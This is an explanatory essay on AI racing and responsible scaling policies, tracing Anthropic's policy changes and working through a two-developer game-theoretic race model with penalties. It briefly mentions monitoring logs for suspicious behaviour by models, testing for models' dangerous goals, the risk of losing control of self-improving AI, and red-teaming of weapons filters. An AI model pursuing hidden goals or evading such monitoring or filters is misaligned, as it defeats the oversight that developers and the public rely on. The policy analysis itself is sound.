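# Mandated responsible scaling policies and universal safety standards as tools against AI racing

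## What an AI race is and what a responsible scaling policy does

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A common worry is that each moves faster, or spends less on safety, than it thinks wise because it expects the others to press ahead regardless. One proposed remedy is to bind them all to the same responsible scaling policy (RSP) or to some other universal safety standard, meaning one set of minimum safety requirements for every frontier developer. An RSP is a developer's written policy that ties safeguards to its models' capabilities. In the strict form, the developer promises to pause if the safeguards are not ready. Developers first wrote these policies for themselves. Governments could impose a shared policy or standard by law, or developers and states could agree to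 one among themselves.

### Racing and ordinary competition

A developer is racing when it goes faster, or spends less on safety, than it would if its rivals did not press ahead. Much of what people call competition, such as undercutting a rival's prices or hurrying out a feature that customers want, is not racing in this sense unless the company gives up safety work or a slower pace it would have preferred. Competition can also favour caution. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of expert opinion, records a comment that developers will want to avoid an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident because the public and regulators would turn against them.

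Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less careful one. Suppose two developers each want six months of testing. One cuts its testing to three months, and the other does the same to keep up. Neither has gained on the other, and each has done half the testing it wanted. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this as a collective action problem in which every company invests less in safety than it would like, while their relative positions stay much the same. States can end up in the same position if each believes that the others will not adopt comparable safety measures.

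Developers can hurry releases for reasons other than racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model, splits the problem into discounting (a preference for rewards now over rewards later), a hazard externality (a disaster harms others besides the developer that causes it) and a contest for the prize of being ahead. Only the contest is racing as defined above. A developer with no rivals would still be impatient and would leave the public to bear part of the damage from an accident. It might also be wrong about how dangerous its model is.

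Outsiders can rarely tell these motives apart by watching companies, so laboratory experiments help. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Misjudging the risk or having a taste for it would not by itself explain why participants responded to their opponent. Because company boards may behave differently from people playing a game, the experiment is better evidence that the competitive motive exists than of how much it speeds up the industry.

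### What "less racing" could mean

People who call for less AI racing may want slower growth in capabilities, more safety work for each advance in capabilities, or a lower chance of catastrophe. A rule can achieve one of these without the others.

Suppose each step up in capability carries a 2 percent chance of disaster. Ten steps then carry a chance of about 18 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁰), whether they take two years or ten. Slower growth delays the danger, which has some value, but it lowers the total risk only if somebody uses the extra time to reduce the risk per step. If safety work halves the risk per step, the total falls to a little under 10 percent, whether or not the developer slows down.

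The chance of catastrophe also depends on more than one company. If a careful developer slows down and does more safety work per step, the world might still become more dangerous because a careless developer takes the lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) rests on the argument that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

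A responsible scaling policy (RSP) mainly affects how much safety work accompanies each step in capability. It slows capability growth only when the safeguards are late. Pacing proposals would limit how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Anthropic now treats the two as separate questions. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company's roadmap of 19 October 2026 treats the speed of research as a policy matter alongside safeguards for particular models. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers would withhold it if they saw signs of trouble, either by choice or because a rule required it.

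### How a responsible scaling policy works

An RSP is built from if-then commitments. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes their general form: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to put them in place. An RSP combines several of these commitments with procedures for carrying them out. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, lists five components: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability.

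To see how these fit together, we can follow one model through them. Suppose a developer is partway through training a model called Heron.

The developer has already set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which an if-then commitment applies. Heron's threshold concerns biological weapons. In the Carnegie example, a model reaches the threshold if it can advise a malicious person well enough to give him a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person has a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend.

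The next step is evaluation. Testers can't directly check whether Heron could help someone make the weapon, since that would involve making it. Instead, they set easier tasks, such as questions that an expert adviser could answer. If Heron does badly even on these, it is unlikely to be able to stand in for the expert. Testers have to use good prompts, extra training and tools to draw out what the model can do, or a dangerous model may look harmless.

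The timing of tests also matters, because a model can cross the threshold between two of them. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to testing every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted to count better training methods as if they were extra computing power). It aimed to design the tests to give a warning at one sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin. In the worst case, Heron falls just short of the warning level at one test. By the next test its effective compute has quadrupled, but the threshold is six times the warning level, so effective compute would have to grow by another factor of 1.5 to reach it.

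That calculation depends on how reliable the tests are. In a review of the policy's first year, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its updates page, the company conceded that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It said its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

Suppose Heron now reaches the warning level. The policy requires two kinds of safeguard. The developer can train the model further only if its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are secure against theft, because a thief could strip out the model's training to refuse harmful requests. The developer can let people use the model, including its own staff, only if there are protections against misuse, such as monitoring and filters that expert testers have failed to get around.

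Heron's filters are ready but its security is not, so under Anthropic's 2023 procedure the developer would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, the developer would write a better test, amend the policy and resume training. If Heron really was close to the threshold, training would stay paused until the security was in place. If Heron had already passed the threshold, the developer would lock down the weights immediately and senior executives would consider deleting them. If the security had been ready but the filters had not, the developer could have kept training Heron but not released it.

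The pause makes the policy strict, but rivals can exploit it. METR warned in 2023 that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones moved ahead as fast as they could.

### Rules about procedure and rules about substance

Anthropic's first policy separated requirements for its models and security from the steps that would let others trust the system. The same distinction applies to every later rule. Procedural rules require a developer to take steps such as publishing a framework, reporting incidents or showing test results to its board. Substantive rules forbid it to train or release a model until a specified safeguard exists. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) states a substantive rule as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

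Companies' own frameworks include both rules that set a condition for safeguards and rules that leave the decision to a committee. According to a comparison by Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development of a model at the "critical" level until its safeguards meet the standard for that level. NVIDIA's framework, at its highest risk score, calls for a detailed risk assessment and approval by an independent committee.

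This difference matters a lot for racing. Publishing a framework takes staff time, and a rival that skips the task gains little. A developer that holds back a finished model can lose months of sales and perhaps its lead, which creates a temptation to defect that a purely procedural rule does little to reduce. A developer could comply in full and still set its threshold so high that no model ever reaches it. The argument for starting with procedural rules is that nobody yet knows exactly which thresholds and safeguards are right. The Carnegie Endowment said in 2024 that it was probably too early for governments to prescribe particular if-then commitments. An intermediate kind of rule requires each developer to follow whatever framework it has written. This gives the developer's promises some force but still lets the developer choose the threshold.

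### Three ways to adopt a rule

The same text can bind a developer in quite different ways, depending on who adopted it.

| Mode of adoption | Who writes the rule | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company alone | The company, which can also rewrite it | Its own staff and board, and any reviewer it hires | Reputation, and the trust of staff and customers |
| Voluntary multilateral adoption | The developers or states that join | Each member for itself, unless they appoint a common inspector | Reputation, and the risk that other members stop complying |
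| Mandate | A legislature, or an agency it empowers | A public enforcer, which may rely on company reports or outside auditors | A legal penalty |

Anthropic's current policy is an example of the first of these. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board. Staff can report breaches anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. Nobody outside the company can fine it for a breach or stop it from changing the policy.

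In voluntary multilateral adoption, several developers or states accept the same rule though no law compels them to. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks. Such an agreement lets each member make its restraint depend on the restraint of the others, provided that they can observe one another. Another comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that developers could arrange this by forming a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders, which would set minimum standards and let them police each other. Presumably, a developer that broke the standards would risk losing its insurance.

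A mandate is a legal duty that a public body enforces with penalties. It applies even to developers that would never have volunteered, and a company cannot drop it when it becomes inconvenient. Its weak point is that it is hard to enforce across national borders. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but this is much harder outside the bounds of a sovereign state.

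Whether a rule is voluntary or mandatory does not determine how much it demands. In 2023 Anthropic voluntarily adopted a demanding substantive rule. California's SB 53 is legally binding, but according to Bengio and colleagues, it requires incident reporting and transparency about safety frameworks. Knowing that a rule is mandatory therefore helps little in predicting whether it would ever hold back a model like Heron.

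The idea of an RSP came from METR, then called ARC Evals, which credits much of the intellectual content to the researcher Paul Christiano. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023, thanking both, and METR set out the general case a week later. The British government was promoting a similar idea under the name "responsible capability scaling", and Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called for all frontier developers to adopt such policies. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that by early 2026, 11 other companies had similar frameworks, and that these had served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. From the start, METR had described RSPs as a first step that developers could take themselves, not as a substitute for regulation, and had expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. In February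 2026, as the laws were arriving, Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause, arguing that some promises make sense only if other companies match them.

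## Responsible scaling policies adopted by one company at a time

Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. The 2023 policy let the company loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund, writing for the research centre GovAI, cite the policy's example of a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless somebody stopped it. Anthropic made this exception much broader in October 2024. It could now lower its safeguards, and so avoid pausing, if even one other developer passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In that case it would also press the US government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers seem to have missed it.

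### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It also stopped specifying safeguards two capability levels ahead, and dropped a promise to write an "affirmative case" once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. That document would have explained how the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic kept its existing protections, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which include filters that stop its models from helping people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons.

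Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would be a clear enough signal to persuade governments and other companies to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are released before they finish. The US government had also shown little interest in safety rules. Finally, a single company might be unable to implement some of the higher safeguards. The research organisation RAND had described its top level of security for model weights, meant to withstand the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible".

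Williams and Freund report a further reason, which is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could oblige it to pay for very costly safeguards or to pause. This is a weakness of a strict RSP, but it comes from letting the developer judge its own models. It could be fixed by removing the penalty or by having somebody else judge the models. Anthropic itself wrote in version 3.0 that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide whether each frontier developer's safety arguments were adequate.

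### What replaced it

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. One goal was to develop an internal method that was at least as good at getting past its weapons filters as all the outsiders it pays to try. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had only moderate confidence that it would succeed by January 2027, and finished in October 2026. This is some evidence that a company can use public goals to get safety work done without a threat to pause. However, Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result itself.

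It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and the riskier of its internal ones. Each report must assess the overall risk and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, breaks its case about misaligned models into eight claims and includes a review of the argument by Claude, the company's own model. If Anthropic thinks its models are dangerous in absolute terms, it must say so even if rivals' models are equally dangerous. If it relies heavily on the comparison with rivals to justify going ahead, it must describe how its safeguards compare with theirs, and both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

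External review is required in fewer cases. Anthropic must arrange a review if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Since April 2026, the trust can also ask for one. The reviewers see a nearly complete version of the report, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and publish their own findings. Those findings can embarrass the company, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide what to do about a model.

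### The company's plans and its advice to the industry

For each capability threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The two lists are much the same for ordinary biological and chemical weapons, where Anthropic expects to meet both, but they differ at the threshold for automated AI research.

There, Anthropic lists activities it plans to carry out itself. It will run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and test its models for bad tendencies. Its recommendation for the industry is much more demanding. Each developer should make a strong argument that nobody, even with the backing of a leading state, will become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its model. The argument should also cover the developer's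 own insiders, including its chief executive, and the chance that the model itself has dangerous goals.

Anthropic could finish everything in its own plan, still be unable to make that argument, and be allowed under the plan to carry on anyway. In effect, it has replaced its substantive rule for the most dangerous models with a procedural one, and kept the substantive rule only as advice.

One argument for common rules is that developers bound by a credible industry-wide regime would have to guard their model weights only against those outside it, not against one another. A safeguard too expensive for one company alone may therefore cost less if every company adopts it.

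### When a rival's conduct changes Anthropic's duties

An appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors" lists three situations in which Anthropic takes on extra duties because of where its rivals stand.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe | Yes, until it can make the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
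| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it matches them |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

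The first two rows depend on the term "highly capable". A model is highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. This happens if the model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. If effective compute normally grew 9-fold each year, doubled progress would make it grow 81-fold.

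Suppose that Anthropic and two rivals are all a few months from a highly capable model, and that one rival is careful and the other is not. The duty in the first row doesn't apply because Anthropic is not clearly ahead, and the duty in the second doesn't apply because not every competitor is careful. Anthropic therefore has no duty to delay, even though this is the situation people have in mind when they worry about a race.

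Even a clear lead gives limited protection. If Anthropic is four months ahead and its safeguards need six months to finish, its duty to wait could lapse before they are ready. The appendix also calls for clear or strong evidence about what competitors are doing, which Anthropic concedes it will often lack. Without that evidence, no firm duty applies and Anthropic has to use its judgement.

The company has revised the policy four times since February. The current version, 3.4, leaves the three situations unchanged. In April, after readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances, and the appendix now includes a statement that the company would "strongly consider" doing so. In July it narrowed the research threshold, which is not crossed if AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace the same.

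OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks also take rivals' behavior into account. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework warns that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether others across the field adopt similar ones, but gives no test for deciding.

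OpenAI's clause starts from a high requirement and lets a rival's bad conduct lower it. Anthropic used to do the same, but as Williams and Freund point out, it now starts from a lower requirement and lets good conduct by rivals, or a clear lead, raise it. When a developer can't find out what a rival has done, OpenAI's high requirement stays in place, while Anthropic's stricter requirement doesn't take effect. Anthropic's approach is also hard to generalise, because if every developer adopted the second row of the table, each could wait for the others to become careful first.

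### Does a lone pause help the least careful developer?

Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its own ability to do safety research. In June 2026, the company accepted that a pause by one developer would be easier to arrange, but thought it would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. It thought a useful pause would need several well-resourced developers and rules about what starts it, what ends it and who oversees it.

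Whether this is right depends on the kind of danger. Suppose two developers are about to train equally powerful models, and the careful one's model has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster while the careless one's has a 5 percent chance. If the chances are independent and both go ahead, the chance of at least one disaster is about 6.9 percent (1 − 0.98 × 0.95). If the careful developer pauses, the chance falls to 5 percent. The pause therefore makes the world safer unless it pushes the rival's risk above 6.9 percent, which could happen if the rival had been relying on the careful developer's published research.

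But suppose only the first developer to get there matters, because its lead lets it shape whatever comes next. Then the pause replaces a 2 percent risk with a 5 percent risk, and Anthropic is right. The argument is therefore strongest for recursive self-improvement, where AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems and a small lead might grow quickly. It is weaker for accidents that any developer might cause. A lone pause may make little difference to the risk from biological weapons, since a terrorist needs only one unguarded model.

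Anthropic's argument also leaves out the company's own effect on the speed of the race. Amodei admits that being ahead "accelerates the field". If so, a leader that pauses stops speeding up the others, and the careless developer might arrive later. A paused company could also continue safety research on its existing models, at least until they fell too far behind to be informative. In February Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so its case rested on a forecast.

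Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but think Anthropic overlooks in its argument the value of a pause as a credible signal that the company takes the danger seriously. Such a signal might have prompted governments or rivals to act. A Risk Report in which the company admitted to unacceptable risk but defended releasing the model would draw much less attention. They think dropping the commitment makes such a release more likely, and fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without replacing them with anything like Risk Reports.

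They first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but ended up more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company would break or explain away. They would still have liked Anthropic to commit to more on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or a rule that the board must approve models above a certain capability. Neither would put it at much of a disadvantage in a race. They also argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should push for it harder than it has.

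### November 2026

Anthropic soon had to apply the new policy to the threshold it worried about most, the one for AI-accelerated research. On 10 November 2026 it disclosed, in an amendment to its share-sale filing, that it had met this threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. METR had already said in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it was plausible Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold in July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

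Before February, Anthropic's policy would have meant a pause if the company reached such a threshold without the matching safeguards, unless it used its escape clause. Under version 3.4, reaching the threshold meant going ahead with the security projects, logging and testing in the company's own plan. It was less clear whether Anthropic had any duty to delay, because those duties apply only if a highly capable model exists or is imminent. Zinner notes that the filing did not identify the future models Anthropic had in mind or when it expected them. He found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications and would report further.

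Eight days later, *The MisAnthropic Statement* publicly attacked Anthropic. It says the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and accuses it of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. It also says Anthropic has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and is "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that the organisers partly had in mind the decision to drop the unilateral pause. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led the effort. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, the centre's newsletter, counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. By then Anthropic had sold shares worth more than $81 billion, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

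The signatories disagree about much else. They include Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. Some, such as xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, have worked for Anthropic's competitors. Their agreement is therefore better evidence that Anthropic has lost trust than that they favor the same remedy. The word "quietly" is not quite fair, since Anthropic published the February change with a long explanation. But Williams and Freund say the company had let people wrongly believe that its pause was binding.

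On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, a step close to what it had argued against (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had also delayed training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei presented the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral, and as a first move towards the legislation he was proposing. They went further than Mowshowitz (2026) had expected in October, when he concluded from the share filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators (outside assessors with employee-like access) but would not otherwise slow down alone.

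So a leading developer can hold back without waiting for its rivals, even right after selling shares to the public. But Anthropic can end this pause at any time, and it is too early to know whether competitors will use the time to overtake it. A pause on general release also does little by itself to reduce the danger of AI-accelerated research, which comes from models a company uses internally. The delay to training affects that danger more directly.

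### The race to the top

Anthropic's other answer to its critics is that a careful leading company can get its competitors to improve, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Such a company publishes safety techniques that others can copy, adopts practices that attract good staff, and shares risk analyses that help the public oversee the industry. In recruitment, for example, Amodei says many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this. He sees similar effects among customers and in the media.

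The history of RSPs gives his theory some support. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies have since added biological weapons filters like its own. It is hard to know how much of this was due to Anthropic, because METR and the British government were promoting the same idea at the time. The companies also adopted mostly documents and filters, which do little to weaken a company's position in a race. Job candidates can probably get a company to copy a safety practice that barely slows it down. There is much less reason to think they could get it to give up a six-month lead, especially if they will own shares in it.

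If companies copied Anthropic's first policy because Anthropic was the leader on safety, they may also copy the weaker version for the same reason, as Williams and Freund fear.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raises a more basic objection. Anthropic must lead to have the most influence on other companies' standards, and staying in the lead means racing to build superintelligence. Its rivals then race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety practices. He thinks this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate. It also seems unnecessary to him, because Amodei grants that the race to the top still works, if less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz likes the recruiting dynamic but suspects that some candidates mention a practice because they think it will help them get hired, which would lead other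 companies to overestimate how much it matters.

Amodei acknowledges the tension but replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't. Settling the matter would require knowing how much faster AI has advanced because Anthropic was near the front, and how much safer its rivals have become because of its example. The recruiting story is evidence only about the rivals' safety, and it comes from Anthropic's chief executive.

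## How a rule that binds every developer changes the incentive to race

A mandate would also bind developers that can't be persuaded to follow a good example, and some leading companies want one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind pleading for strict limits on the same day. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out that these companies could, in theory, slow down whenever they liked. But competition drives much of their progress, so their proposals depend on acting together and partly on government regulation. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

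A mandate can change that reasoning in three ways. It imposes the same compliance costs on rivals, so a careful developer no longer pays for precautions its competitors skip. It penalizes unsafe conduct. It also changes what each developer expects the others to do, which matters if a developer would be careful as long as the others were too. One law can have all three effects, but they differ a lot in strength, and a simple game helps to separate them.

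### A race between two developers

This section uses the game that participants played in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. In each round, two developers each choose either safe development, which moves them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moves them one and a half steps and earns more that round. The race lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, and they split it if they tie. A developer that is unsafe in every round and then wins or ties loses everything with probability p.

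Suppose each developer picks one course and keeps to it for the whole race. Its expected earnings are then as follows.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Developer is unsafe | 121.6(1 − p) | 68(1 − p) |

Over nine rounds, two safe developers each earn 1 per round and half the prize of 100, for a total of 59. A safe developer with an unsafe rival earns 0.6 per round and loses the race, for a total of 5.4. The unsafe rival earns 2.4 per round and the whole prize, for a total of 121.6, but loses it all with probability p. Two unsafe developers each earn 2 per round and half the prize, for a total of 68, with the same risk of losing it.

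In an equilibrium, no player gains by changing only its own choice. Mutual safety is an equilibrium if 59 ≥ 121.6(1 − p), which means p must be at least 0.515. Mutual racing is an equilibrium if 68(1 − p) ≥ 5.4, which means p can be at most 0.921. Both developers therefore race if p is below 0.515 and are safe if it is above 0.921. Between those values, either outcome can last once it is established.

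Both developers would earn more from mutual safety than from mutual racing when p is above 0.132. But when p is between 0.132 and 0.515, each would gain by racing if the other stayed safe, so mutual safety does not hold on its own. Developers have the best reason to ask for a law that binds them all when p is in this range.

### Equal costs

When p is 0.1, a developer that is safe on its own earns 5.4, while its unsafe rival expects 109.4. If a law makes the rival safe too, the first developer earns 59. That gain of 53.6 is more than half the prize, so a company that already follows a rule has a strong commercial reason to want it extended to everyone else.

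People usually call this the level-playing-field argument. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it said that without the law, developers of increasingly powerful models could face "growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The office of Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, also used the phrase "level playing field" in its press release. SB 53 put into law commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily.

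However, imposing the same cost on every developer does not by itself make safe development more attractive. Suppose a law requires paperwork that costs each developer 3, whether it develops safely or not. Every number in the table falls by 3, so the gap between safe and unsafe development and both cut-offs stay the same. A law that requires developers to publish a framework but sets no requirements for its contents is close to this case. Costs affect the race only if a developer could avoid them by being unsafe, and then something has to stop it from doing so. The level-playing-field argument therefore assumes enforcement.

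Equal costs also leave the developers in the same order, so a developer that is behind when a law takes effect will still be behind after everyone complies. In the experiment, players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often.

### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty for being unsafe has an expected size F, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the developer owes the penalty whether or not it wins, being unsafe now earns 121.6(1 − p) − F against a safe rival and 68(1 − p) − F against an unsafe one.

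When p is 0.1, mutual safety becomes an equilibrium once F reaches 109.4 − 59, or 50.4. Mutual racing stops being an equilibrium when F passes 61.2 − 5.4, or 55.8. If F is below 50.4, both developers keep racing and pay the fine as a cost of doing business.

When p is 0.6, mutual safety is an equilibrium even without a penalty, because a developer that raced alone would expect only 48.6 instead of 59. But mutual racing is also an equilibrium unless the penalty F exceeds 27.2 − 5.4 = 21.8. A much smaller penalty is enough to rule out mutual racing in this case.

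So the less a developer fears for itself, the larger the penalty has to be. This is a problem for a legislature, because the developers that most need a law may be the least worried. When p is 0.1, the law also leaves both developers slightly worse off, since each would earn 61.2 by racing and 59 by being safe. The law then has to be justified by the harm that racing does to other people.

An expected penalty of 50.4 is about half the prize, but if the enforcer catches only one violator in four, the fine has to be about 202, or twice the prize. The required expected penalty also grows with the prize. When p is 0.1, it rises by 4 for every 10 added to the prize, because an outright winner keeps nine tenths of the prize on average and a developer that ties gets half. With a prize of 1,000, it would be about 410. If a statute caps the fine at a fixed sum, the fine could therefore deter developers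 in the year the statute passes and be too small a few years later. A fine set as a share of revenue would keep up with the prize better, but most of the prize lies in the future, and a developer's current revenue could be small by comparison.

Another approach is to take away the prize. Suppose a developer that gets caught is out of the race but keeps its earnings from the rounds, which come to 21.6. When p is 0.1, mutual safety is then an equilibrium if the enforcer catches at least 57 percent of violators. With a prize of 1,000, it needs to catch only 46 percent, so this penalty remains effective as the stakes rise. In practice, the penalty would be an order to withdraw a model, or to stop training for long enough that rivals catch up. The order would have to come before the violator's lead became too large to undo.

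The calculation so far assumes that each developer is either safe or unsafe for the whole race. If developers can switch from round to round, *Falling Behind* finds that always being safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels it tested, because a rival can be unsafe once, gain half a step, and be safe from then on. In a nine-round race where p is 0.6, this rival runs a risk of less than 7 percent and has an expected payoff of about 103, compared with 59 for staying safe. Deterring that single breach would take a penalty of about 44, although the same game needed no penalty to sustain mutual safety when developers could not switch. Half a step will rarely decide a real race, but a short violation at the right moment can be worth nearly as much as a long one, so a penalty proportional to the breach's length may be much too small.

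### What each developer expects of the others

When mutual safety and mutual racing are both stable outcomes, a developer's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose p is 0.6 and there is no penalty. A developer then does better by being safe only if it thinks its rival is at least 68 percent likely to be safe too. If it puts the chance at 60 percent, it races, even though both developers would be better off if both were safe.

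Even a modest penalty greatly reduces how confident a developer must be that its rival won't race. If the penalty, F, is 10, the developer needs to be only 37 percent confident. That penalty is less than half of the 21.8 needed to rule out mutual racing, but it may still be enough to prevent it, because each developer knows that the other faces the same penalty. A mandate can also raise confidence directly by requiring inspections or reports that let developers see that their rivals are complying. A law that nobody expects the government to enforce would neither deter racing nor raise confidence.

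A developer's expectations about its rival matter much less when p is 0.1. Even if a developer is certain that its rival will be safe, the penalty needed to keep it safe falls only from 55.8 to 50.4. Reassuring developers about their rivals can therefore make a large difference only if they fear the consequences of their own carelessness.

In the game, the risk falls only on the developer that takes it, but a real catastrophe could hit everyone, including developers that had been careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to artificial general intelligence, finds that a catastrophe shared by all the players cancels out of each player's decision about whether to race. If a company expects to suffer the same disaster whether it or its rival causes it, fear of the disaster gives it little reason to let the rival go first. The shared risk cancels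 out completely only if somebody will take it anyway, and a developer whose restraint would remove part of the danger still has some reason to hold back. But a company could sincerely believe that the overall danger is very high and still behave as if its own p were low, in which case the law would need the larger penalties.

### An earlier model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models safety as something that teams trade for speed. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Safety levels run from 0 to 1, and the winner's level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. Capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so when μ is small, differences in safety affect who wins more than differences in capability do. Enmity, e, measures how much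 each team minds losing. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

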